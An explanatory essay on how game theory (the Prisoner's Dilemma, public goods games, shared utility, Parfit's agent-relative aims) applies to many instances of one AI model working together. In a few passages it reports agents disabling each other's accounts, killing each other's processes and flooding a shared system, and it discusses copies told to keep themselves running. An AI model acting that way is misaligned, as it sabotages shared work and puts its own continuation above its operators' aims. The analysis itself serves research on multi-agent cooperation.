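# Shared Utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma among Copies of One AI

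## The Prisoner's Dilemma and what AI instances have in common

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Researchers in many fields use the game to study how sensible individual choices can lead to a result that none of the individuals wanted.

The Prisoner's Dilemma now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI companies run many copies of one model at the same time, often on one task, and what one copy does affects how well the others do. These copies can have several things in common, but only some of them affect the incentive to defect. The fact that the copies share a model and usually a goal is therefore not enough to show that none of them has a reason to defect on another.

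### One round of the game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them of a minor firearms offence. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

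The table below shows Game 1. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates (here 3). R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate (2). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating while the other defects (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

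If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do or know B's payoffs. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. The game looks the same from B's side, so B should defect as well.

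A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In Game 1, when both players cooperate, either can switch and go from 2 to 3. When only one cooperates, that player can switch and go from 0 to 1. When both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Choosing at random doesn't create another, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff.

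Both players have reason to regret this outcome, because each would have received 2 instead of 1 if both had chosen differently. But neither can bring that about alone, and neither wishes that it alone had chosen differently, because it would then have received 0.

A player who cooperates in Game 1 lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Cooperating therefore increases the total payoff, even though the cooperator gets less.

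The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't have to stand for selfish interests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same trap can catch players who are pursuing any goals at all. Two fundraisers for different charities could find themselves in Game 1 even if neither wanted any money for themselves. But the payoffs must include everything the player cares about. Saying that a kinder player would cooperate therefore doesn't solve the dilemma, because a player who cared enough about the other would have different payoffs and would be playing a different game.

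In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play Game 1 with exactly these payoffs and told each to maximise its own points. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed the two actions. These results are weak evidence about the models' character, because defecting is the correct response to that instruction.

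### The same problem with many players

Teams of AI agents usually have more than two members. The standard extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups is the *public goods game*. Each of *n* players starts with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pool. The pool grows by some multiplier, and all players then get equal shares, including those who contributed nothing.

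Kundu and colleagues use a version with three players and a multiplier of 3/2. Each unit a player contributes becomes 1.5 units, split equally among all three, so the contributor gets back 0.5.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Keeping the unit is better by 0.5 in every row, so it strictly dominates contributing. Yet all three get 1.5 each if they all contribute, and only 1 each if they all keep their units. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier lies between 1 and *n*. Nobody should contribute when it is below 1, because contributing then destroys value, while above *n* contributing is in each player's own interest because it gets back more than it put in.

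In this model, players have less incentive to contribute as the group grows. With a thousand players and the same multiplier, a contributor gets back 0.0015 of the unit it gave up, although everyone would still be better off if everyone contributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and Brooks question whether this applies to real public goods, where they argue each extra contribution is often worth less than the one before. The temptation to keep one's unit would then grow with the number of people already contributing, not with the size of the group itself.

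A broadly similar situation has already occurred among AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, they set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

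### What counts as an instance

A language model consists of *weights*, the large set of numbers that training produces. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own prompt (the instructions it starts from), memory and context (the text it has to work with at a given moment). Two instances of one model can work at the same time without access to what the other is doing.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model itself from two kinds of instance. A *physical instance* is a chip running the model. A *virtual instance* is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, regardless of which hardware does the computing. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains that, on their view, a virtual instance ends when a different model takes over, even if the user sees one unbroken conversation.

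The virtual instance is the natural unit for game theory, because a player is whatever makes a choice, and the weights and a particular context make the choice together. Instances of one model can and do choose differently when their contexts differ. Treating the weights alone as the player would dismiss the dilemma too quickly, because it would count two copies of a model as a single player.

Copies are also cheap, because developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Very large teams are now in use. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found it involved about 10,000 agents running at once, and the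 work took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. Two months later, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, and they claimed tasks and left notes for one another in a shared database.

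### Four things two instances can share

People often describe such agents as "the same AI". That can mean that they have the same weights, the same prompt and context, or the same objective, or that they reach the same decision. In practice, each of these can occur without the others.

In Anthropic's experiments, three instances of one model had the same weights but little else in common. Researchers asked each instance to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that killed each other's processes in a loop. Their identical weights did not prevent the conflict, because the software could end up in only one language. Some runs ended in a truce, including almost all of those with Mythos 5, one of the newer models.

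Two agents can share a prompt and nothing else. Kundu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the newer models the same instructions and payoffs, but the models had different weights and made different choices. Their objectives also differed, even though every prompt said "Maximise your own points", because "your own" refers to whichever model is reading the prompt.

The AI Village is a long-running project that Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Its organisers gave different AI agents a common goal, along with memory files, separate virtual computers and a group chat. The agents share that stated goal, but each has its own history and chooses for itself what to do next.

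The remaining thing that instances might have in common is their decision. When Kundu's team said nothing about how alike the players were, DeepSeek V4 Pro defected. When they told Gemma 4 that it was 0% similar to its opponent, it also defected. The two models had different weights, prompts and points to maximise, but both defected simply because that was the better move for each.

Anthropic once started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, and 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Sharing weights and a prompt clearly made the agents much more likely to make the same decision, but did not guarantee it, since the other 12 chose something else. The standard for an exact copy is demanding. According to Kundu and colleagues, two instances must have the same base model, quantization (the rounding of the weights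 to save memory), surrounding software and prompt. Even then, if the model randomises, as GPT-4o did, one copy can cooperate while the other defects.

Players who make the same decision don't necessarily cooperate. If two players are certain to act alike, Game 1 can end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Anthropic saw agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settle on one strategy and then all defect at the same moment, which ruined their total score. A separate and disputed question is whether an instance should reason from the fact that its copies will probably choose as it does.

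### Solved, or replaced?

Of the four, only the objective enters the payoff table directly. The weights and the prompt affect the table only through what they lead an instance to value. Suppose two instances in a Prisoner's Dilemma both rank outcomes by the total payoff instead of their own. They then have a *shared utility*, a single ranking of outcomes that every instance acts on, so no outcome is better for one and worse for the other. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. Are there any values of T, R, P and S for which an instance still gains by defecting? If not, will the instances reach the best total?

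The second question is needed because a group can fail in more than one way. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failures: *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate where people do not want them to. A shared utility is meant to prevent conflict. If it does so but leaves miscoordination and collusion as likely as before, or makes them more likely, it has replaced the dilemma with another problem, which may or may not be easier to tolerate.

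Existing experiments don't isolate the effect of the objective very well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent served all the users. The tasks involved a common resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four test environments. Their differing objectives could explain this, but a single agent also has every user's request in one context and doesn't have to coordinate with other agents. It would therefore probably have done better even against a team of agents with the same objective.

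Whether instances face a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs they act on, not on what the people who launched them intended. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so the groups could not all succeed. The company had one goal, which was to settle the problem, and a failed group still contributed by covering an approach that might have worked. But an agent that valued only its own group's success might have had good reason to keep a useful idea to itself.

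## How adding the payoffs together changes the game

The simplest way to give two players a shared utility is to replace each player's payoff with the sum of both payoffs. In Game 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so both now value it at 4. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3, so both value the outcome at 3. Mutual defection is now worth 2 to each player.

If its partner cooperates, an instance now gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, so the dilemma disappears. This doesn't happen in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because the condition T > R > P > S doesn't determine the size of T + S, the total when only one player cooperates.

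### Three possible results

The total is 2R if both players cooperate, 2P if both defect, and T + S if one cooperates and the other defects. Since R is greater than P, 2R is always greater than 2P. But T + S can lie between them, below both or above both. Games 1, 2 and 3 each illustrate one of these cases, and they differ only in T or S.

| | T, R, P, S | Total if both cooperate | Total if only one cooperates | Total if both defect |
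|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Game 2** | 3, 2, 1, -2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Game 3** | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In Game 1, 2R > T + S > 2P. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating raises the total payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperation dominates for players who maximize the total.

In Game 2, 2P > T + S. Cooperating with a defector lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3, from 1 to -2, and raises the defector's by only 2, so the total falls. Two instances might face payoffs like these if each had to convert half of a program to a new format, and a half-converted program was worse than the old one. An instance that cares only about the total should cooperate if its partner will cooperate and defect if its partner will defect, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

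If an instance is unsure what its partner will do and expects it to cooperate with probability *p*, the expected total is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* for cooperating and 1*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* for defecting. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 1/4. This threshold is low, but shared utility does not by itself ensure that the instances meet it.

In Game 3, T + S > 2R. When a player defects on a cooperator, the defector gains 3 and the other player loses only 2, so the best total, 5, comes from one player cooperating and the other defecting. This could happen if two instances shared a processor that ran one large job much more efficiently than two at once. With the payoffs added together, each instance should do the opposite of its partner. There are two equilibria, one for each choice of defector, and two identical instances may have trouble settling which of them should defect.

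So an instance with a shared utility can still gain by defecting, either against a defector in Game 2 or against a cooperator in Game 3. But it gains only when the total rises, so its partner gains too. The two no longer have a conflict of interest, even when defecting is the right move.

Games 2 and 3 would not count as social dilemmas under the definition in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023). That definition requires a player's cooperation to increase the total whatever the others do, and among two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas only those like Game 1 meet that condition. Willis, Du and colleagues argue that games in which cooperation sometimes lowers the total are better seen as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem. This view seems useful for Games 2 and 3, since a shared utility removes the dilemma and leaves the coordination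 problem.

### What the players are adding

A sum makes sense only if the players measure their payoffs in the same units. Suppose A's payoffs in Game 1 were three times as large. A would still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because multiplying its payoffs by 3 doesn't change their order. But the total would be 8 if both cooperated and 9 if A defected while B cooperated. Anyone who cared about the total would then want A to defect and B to cooperate every time. Willis and colleagues' method therefore requires a common currency that all the players value equally. Instances of one model may meet this requirement fairly easily if their work is scored on the same scale. Instances that work for different people may not, because there may be no agreed way to compare what the outcomes are worth to those people.

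A shared utility can also be something other than a sum. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. If both instances in Game 1 similarly ranked outcomes by the lower of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation would be worth 2, mutual defection 1, and one-sided cooperation 0. The instances would have the same objective, but cooperating with a defector would produce a worse outcome by that objective than defecting would. Game 1 would then have two equilibria, like Game 2, and cooperation would be the better choice only if the partner cooperated with probability above 1/3.

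### A best outcome is always an equilibrium

In every common-payoff game, an outcome with the highest payoff is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this observation to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who published a book on the theory of teams in 1972. Because all the players receive the same payoff, a player who gained by switching alone would raise everyone's payoff, so the original outcome could not have had the highest payoff.

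In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the pair, but either player can gain by defecting. A shared utility improves on this because once the group has reached the best outcome, no member has a reason to deviate from it.

The converse is false, because an outcome is an equilibrium whenever no player can do better by changing their choice alone. In Game 2, if both instances are defecting and one stops, the total falls from 2 to 1. They would have to switch together to reach 4. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gives a starker example. Two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither can raise their payoff alone, so the worst outcome is an equilibrium. Making the players care more about each other doesn't help, since they already have identical payoffs.

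Random choices can produce poor equilibria too. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that can each go to a residential area or a business area. Both areas have large groups waiting, and a group can travel only if both taxis come. The taxis share a payoff of 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't. If each taxi chooses by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 if only one taxi changes its strategy. If both went to the business area, they would get 1.

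### How much sharing is enough

Real instances might care about the group's result but not weigh it exactly as much as their own. To represent this, suppose each player maximises its own payoff plus *a* times the other player's payoff. If *a* is 0, the player is purely self-interested, and if *a* is 1, it maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

In Game 1, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so it is worthwhile when 2*a* > 1, or *a* > 1/2. The dilemma therefore disappears well before the players fully share a utility. At *a* = 0.6, a player whose partner cooperates values cooperating at 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 and defecting at 3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.6. The condition 2*a* > 1 has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which also compares a weighted benefit with a cost.

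In other games the weight may have to meet two different conditions:

- If the partner cooperates, a player prefers to cooperate when *a*(R − S) > T − R.
- If the partner defects, a player prefers to cooperate when *a*(T − P) > P − S.

In Game 1, a player will cooperate whatever its partner does if it puts a weight above 1/2 on its partner's payoff. In Game 2, a weight above 1/4 is enough to make it cooperate with a cooperator, but it will cooperate with a defector only if the weight is above 3/2, which means caring more about its partner's payoff than its own. Game 3 reverses the thresholds, so a player needs a weight above 3/2 to cooperate with a cooperator and above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector.

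Partial sharing also leaves a conflict in Game 3 that full sharing removes. At *a* = 0.9, the players agree that one of them should defect, but the defector values that outcome at 5 and the cooperator at only 4.5. Each would therefore rather be the defector. At *a* = 1, neither would mind which role it had.

Apt and Schäfer measure the same thing in a slightly different way. They add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the *selfishness level* of a game as the smallest α at which some best outcome becomes an equilibrium. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, this amounts to giving the other players' payoffs a weight of *a* = α/(1 + α). The selfishness level of Game 1 is 1, which gives *a* = 1/2 again. Adding a constant to all the payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the level.

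But a low selfishness level doesn't always mean that cooperation is likely. Game 2 has a lower level than Game 1, only 1/3, because a small weight is enough to stop a player from leaving mutual cooperation. Yet full sharing removes the bad equilibrium from Game 1 but not from Game 2.

Willis and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, under which a dilemma is resolved only when every player's strategy in a best outcome is dominant. They point out that if a best outcome is merely an equilibrium, there may be several such outcomes, and the players may aim for different ones. Even if there is only one, a player who expects somebody else to deviate may have reason to deviate too.

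In a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, the total payoff is 6 if everyone cooperates, 7 if exactly one player defects, 5 if two defect and 0 if all three do. Sharing the payoffs equally makes each of the three outcomes with a single defector an equilibrium, but it can't make any of them dominant, because it treats the players alike and these outcomes require one player to behave differently. The players can solve this by agreeing in advance who will defect and then sharing their payoffs unequally.

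### Contracts and larger groups

Willis and colleagues assume self-interested players who sign a binding agreement to hand over part of whatever they later receive. If each player in Game 1 keeps a share *s* of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other, cooperation is dominant when *s* is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This is the same threshold as before, because a player that keeps two thirds of its own payoff and gets one third of its partner's values the partner's payoff half as much as its own.

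Developers could presumably produce the same effect without any contract between the instances by changing how they score them during training. However, training might not make the instances act on those scores.

The calculation for a public goods game is similar. With *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, a player who contributes one unit gets back *m*/*n*, so contributing costs it 1 − *m*/*n*. Each of the other *n* − 1 players receives *m*/*n*. If the contributor gives each of their payoffs weight *a*, it should contribute when

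*a* × (*n* − 1) × *m*/*n* > 1 − *m*/*n*, which simplifies to *a* > (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)).

In a public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 2, each unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.8 and raises the other nine players' combined payoff by 1.8. A player will therefore contribute only if the weight it gives to the others' payoffs, relative to its own, is above 0.8/1.8, or 4/9. Apt and Schäfer's formula gives this game a selfishness level of 0.8, which converts to the same weight, since 0.8/(1 + 0.8) is 4/9.

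The table compares the three measures. In the last column, the entries for the public goods games are for players who divide what they give away equally among the others. The most these players can keep is *m*/*n*.

| Game | Weight on each other player | Selfishness level | Largest share of own payoff a player can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Public goods, 10 players, multiplier 2 | 4/9 | 0.8 | 1/5 |
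| Public goods, 1,000 players, multiplier 2 | 0.4995 | 0.998 | 1/500 |

The measures describe the same thresholds but can make them look very different. Going from ten players to a thousand hardly changes the weight each player must give to each of the others. But a player that gives a weight of about a half to each of 999 others puts very little of its total weight on its own payoff. In terms of contracts, it has to give away 99.8% of what it earns. To get a thousand instances to contribute to a common pool, developers would probably need more than a modest bonus for the group's success on top of a mainly individual score.

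A larger group doesn't always require a larger weight, though. Apt and Schäfer also study a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* and every other player receives the full benefit *b*, instead of a share of it. The required weight is then *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1)), which falls as the group grows. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, it is 1/2 for two players and 1/18 for ten. The notes that Anthropic's agents left for one another in a shared database may be closer to this game than to the public goods game, because one agent can read a note without leaving less of it for the others.

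Sharing payoffs with the right players can also help. Willis and colleagues consider three players in a circle, where defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives 3 to the next player only. If the players divide what they give away equally, each can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff before defecting becomes the better choice. If each player gives only to the one whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep up to 3/4, however many players are in the circle. An instance may therefore need to value only the results of the instances its own work affects, rather than those of a whole organisation.

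### When a nearly shared utility is not enough

In Game 1, small departures from a shared utility do little harm, as these thresholds suggest. Suppose both instances value the total but each also gets a private bonus for defecting. Defecting alone lowers the total by 1, so cooperation remains dominant as long as the bonus is less than 1.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which a small private bonus has a much worse effect. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose how good to make it. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and its users care only about the overall quality. The agents care about it too, but an agent also gets a bonus if it chooses a lower quality than the other. If they choose the same quality, each gets half the bonus.

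In the example, quality runs from 0 to 7 and the bonus is 4. If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one lowers its quality to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and the other gets 6. If both are at 6, each gets 8, and dropping to 5 pays 9. At every level above 0, when both agents have the same quality, an agent that drops one step loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. When both choose 0, neither can go lower, and an agent that raised its quality alone would lose its half of the bonus without improving the service. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 2 instead of the 9 each would get if both chose 7.

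Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the agents' objectives as close as one likes to the users' objective. The bonus here is 4 on a scale of 7, but if quality ran from 0 to 1,000, the same bonus would be only 0.4% of the range. Undercutting by one step would still gain 2 and lose 1, so the agents would still end up at 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms, which adjust each agent to increase its own payoff, to lead to 0 too.

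The private bonus should therefore be compared with the harm from the smallest profitable step, not with everything at stake. The quality game would be safe if each step down harmed the agent by more than half the bonus. Developers might find this hard to arrange where quality varies almost continuously, as in a long report or a large piece of software, because a slightly worse version nearly always exists that saves an instance a little effort.

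But small steps don't always lead to disaster. Apt and Schäfer analyse a common resource from which each player takes some fraction, with each unit becoming less valuable as total use rises. The group does best when it uses half of the resource. The selfishness level is infinite, which means that no weight below 1 makes a best outcome an equilibrium. With ten players and a weight of 0.9, however, there is an equilibrium in which they take equal amounts, use about 52% of the resource, and get 99.8% of the best possible total payoff. Purely self-interested players in the corresponding equilibrium would use 91% and get only a third of the best possible total. The losses stay small at a weight of 0.9 because each further bit of overuse harms the group more than the last, so players soon have no reason to take more. In the quality game, each step down harms the group by the same amount, so players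 keep stepping down until they reach the lowest quality.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general result, consistent with both examples, that if each player's payoff is always within ε of a common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by leaving an equilibrium of the common-payoff game. In the quality game, the gain from the first undercut is only 1, well within that limit. The result limits how much a player can gain from one change, but not how far the group's payoff can fall if the players keep making such changes. It would be more reassuring if the instances ignored small gains than if they were trained to pursue every one.

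The quality game also shows that players can have nearly equal payoffs without caring about each other's. The agents' payoffs never differ by more than 4, but each agent gives the other's payoff no weight. Apt and Schäfer's results for an equivalent game, the Traveler's Dilemma, imply that a weight of 1/3 is enough for both agents choosing 7 to be an equilibrium. Both choosing 0 would remain an equilibrium too. It would also be one if the agents had no bonus and cared only about the quality of the service, because neither agent alone can improve the weaker part when both parts are equally bad.

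### Partial sharing in repeated play

Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate even without caring about each other, because each can threaten to punish the other for defecting. Suppose that two self-interested players in Game 1 both cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who defects first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If players value each round δ times as much as the one before, cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/2.

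*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruism can undermine arrangements like this. Altruists may be so reluctant to punish a betrayal that they have difficulty enforcing agreements. Other people can also exploit them. In Game 1, if only one instance values the total, it will cooperate and get 0, while its self-interested partner will defect and get 3.

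Povey (2011), in *The socially optimal level of altruism*, works out the argument about punishment in a model where players take turns. Each player has one opportunity to do 1 unit of harm to somebody else, and would gain some amount between 0 and 1 by doing it. The group does best if nobody ever takes the opportunity. To deter people from taking it, the players can threaten that everyone who moves later will direct their own harm at the offender. Giving more weight to other people's welfare then has three effects:

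- Players have less to gain from harming others.
- They are less willing to carry out a punishment.
- Punishment hurts them less, because they put some value on what the punishers gain from it.

As the weight on other people's welfare approaches 1, the temptation to do harm shrinks, but the threat of punishment shrinks faster. Suppose that all gains between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that later players punish only when they would want to do the harm anyway. Purely self-interested players can then avoid all harm if δ is at least 1/2. The minimum δ rises to 0.62 with a weight of 0.5 and to 0.87 with a weight of 0.9. Harsher punishments can deter people over a wider range, but Povey proves that even these fail if the weight is close enough to 1. At exactly 1, nobody wants to do any harm, so no threats are necessary.

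This doesn't happen in Game 1. With a weight of 1/4, mutual defection is still a credible punishment, and δ needs to be only 0.29 instead of 0.5. Once the weight is high enough that the punishment is no longer credible, cooperation is already dominant and the players don't need the punishment. Partial sharing is dangerous when it weakens the punishment but leaves some of the temptation, as in Povey's model, where a player's gain can be almost as large as the harm. If a developer relied on instances to punish one another, for example by refusing to work with any instance that broke an agreement, giving them a little more concern for each other could therefore make cooperation less stable.

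## Objectives that read the same but conflict

Instances can have different utilities even when developers give them all the same written objective, as they often do. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), a paper on how copies should make decisions, describes two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. (The title doesn't refer to the company Anthropic.) If each nationalist replaced "my country" with the country's name, the disagreement would be obvious. The words "you" and "your" in a prompt can hide a disagreement between instances in the same way.

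### Agent-neutral and agent-relative objectives

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a moral theory *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone the same aims and *agent-relative* if it gives different people different aims. Similarly, an agent-neutral objective describes the same state of the world whoever holds it, while an agent-relative objective refers to its holder. "Let there be less deception" is agent-neutral, and "don't deceive anyone yourself" is agent-relative. Someone with only the first aim would tell one lie to prevent ten, but someone with the second would not.

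According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011), philosophers have drawn this distinction in three main ways, which are incompatible. Parfit's version is the useful one here because it depends on whether the agents want the same thing.

An agent-relative objective needn't be selfish. A parent who wants "my children" not to starve isn't thinking of himself, but a neighbour with the same wish wants it for different children. An agent-neutral objective can also take account of who does what. For example, everyone could share the aim that parents care for their own children, and could promote it in other people's families as well as their own.

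### Swapping two instances

A simple test can show whether an objective conflicts with itself when two instances hold it. The test is whether either instance would rank a possible outcome differently if what happens to the two of them were swapped and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose A defects and B cooperates in Game 1, so A gets 3 and B gets 0. After the swap, A gets 0 and B gets 3. If each values its own payoff, A ranks the new outcome lower and B ranks it higher. If each values the total, both rank the outcomes equally, because the total is 3 either way.

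The test works because each instance applies the same words from its own position. Let *u*A(*x*, *y*) be the value A puts on an outcome in which *x* happens to A and *y* happens to B. If the objective doesn't name a particular instance, then *u*B(*x*, *y*) = *u*A(*y*, *x*). If no swap matters to A, *u*A(*y*, *x*) also equals *u*A(*x*, *y*), so A and B assign the same value to each outcome and have a shared utility. If A prefers an outcome to its swapped version, B prefers the swapped version. An objective that names an instance, such as "keep instance A running", is an exception. A swap then matters to both instances, but they don't conflict because they agree about which outcome is better.

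"Maximise total revenue" passes because a swap doesn't change the total. If A brings in £30,000 and B brings in £10,000, the total is £40,000 before and after. But the objective has to specify whose revenue counts. Two instances working for competing shops would probably each count only their own shop's revenue, and would then disagree.

"Maximise your score" fails the test if each instance has its own score, but passes if every member of a team always receives the same score. Applying the test therefore requires knowing what the words in an objective refer to.

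"Satisfy your user" fails when the instances have different users. Parfit describes a similar problem, the Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma, in which the prisoners' lawyers make the choice. If both lawyers put their own clients first, both clients do worse than if neither lawyer did. The problem comes from giving priority to someone, and Parfit writes that "it makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or others". Two instances that each serve only their own user can therefore face Game 1.

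Two instances can have conflicting aims even when they serve the same user. Parfit distinguishes between the aim that my child benefits and the aim that *I* benefit my child. Similarly, both instances might aim for the user to get a good answer, or each might aim to be the one that provides it. In the second case, an instance could have a reason to keep a useful result from the other.

Two copies that are both told "Keep this instance running" have conflicting objectives if, for example, a computer has room for only one of them. Whether "Keep yourself running" creates the same conflict depends on what "yourself" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines five things that a model's "I" could refer to: its weights, one instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. Two instances that identified with their common weights could agree to keep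 either one running, but they could not if each identified only with its own instance.

### Parfit's argument about common aims

Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, they all do worse by their own aims than if none of them had followed it. Someone successfully follows a theory by doing whichever of their available acts best achieves the aims it gives them. Parfit argues that this kind of self-defeat is impossible when the aims are agent-neutral. His argument can be set out in five steps:

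1. The members of the group have the same aims, so they agree about which outcomes are best.
2. A member follows these aims successfully if, given what the others do, no other act open to that member would have led to a better outcome.
3. If the group brings about a best outcome, no member could have improved on it by acting differently, because there is nothing better.
4. So when a group reaches a best outcome, all its members have successfully followed their aims.
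5. It therefore can't be certain that they will do worse if they all succeed, because reaching a best outcome is one of the ways in which they can all succeed.

The third step is that a best outcome of a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, as Marschak and Radner observed about teams.

With agent-relative aims, the first step fails. Parfit says such aims can be self-defeating when how well each agent does depends partly on what the others do, and no agent's choice affects another's choice. Two instances told to maximise their own scores in one round of Game 1 are in this position. Each gets 1 if both follow the instruction and 2 if neither does. In a more extreme example of Parfit's, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save one of their own children or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, they save two children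 in total instead of the six they could have saved.

Replacing selfishness with pure altruism doesn't necessarily help. Parfit notes that people who give no weight to their own interests can face a similar dilemma. Suppose two instances can each add 2 to their own score or 1 to the other's, and a developer tells both to "maximise the other instance's score". Each will add 1 to the other's score, so both end up with 1, although both would have had 2 if they had each added to their own. "The other instance" refers to something different for each of them, just as "your" does, so this objective also fails the swap test.

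### Objections, and what the argument leaves open

Parfit's argument doesn't show that agents with a common aim will reach a best outcome. If two instances in Game 2 value the total and both defect, neither could have raised the total by changing only its own choice, so both have successfully followed their objective. Parfit accepts this and calls such aims indeterminate. Agents who follow them may not reach the best outcomes, though the aims don't lead them away from those outcomes.

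*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) distinguishes certain from possible self-defeat. In one of its examples of possible self-defeat, two doctors can save a patient only if both come to the hospital, and it would be cruel for just one to come and raise her hopes. Each knows that the other will stay at home whatever happens, so each is right to stay at home too, and the patient dies. Parfit considers possible self-defeat less objectionable than certain self-defeat. Fullhart finds it harder to deal with, because we want to blame the doctors for the patient's death even though each made the right choice given what the other was going to do.

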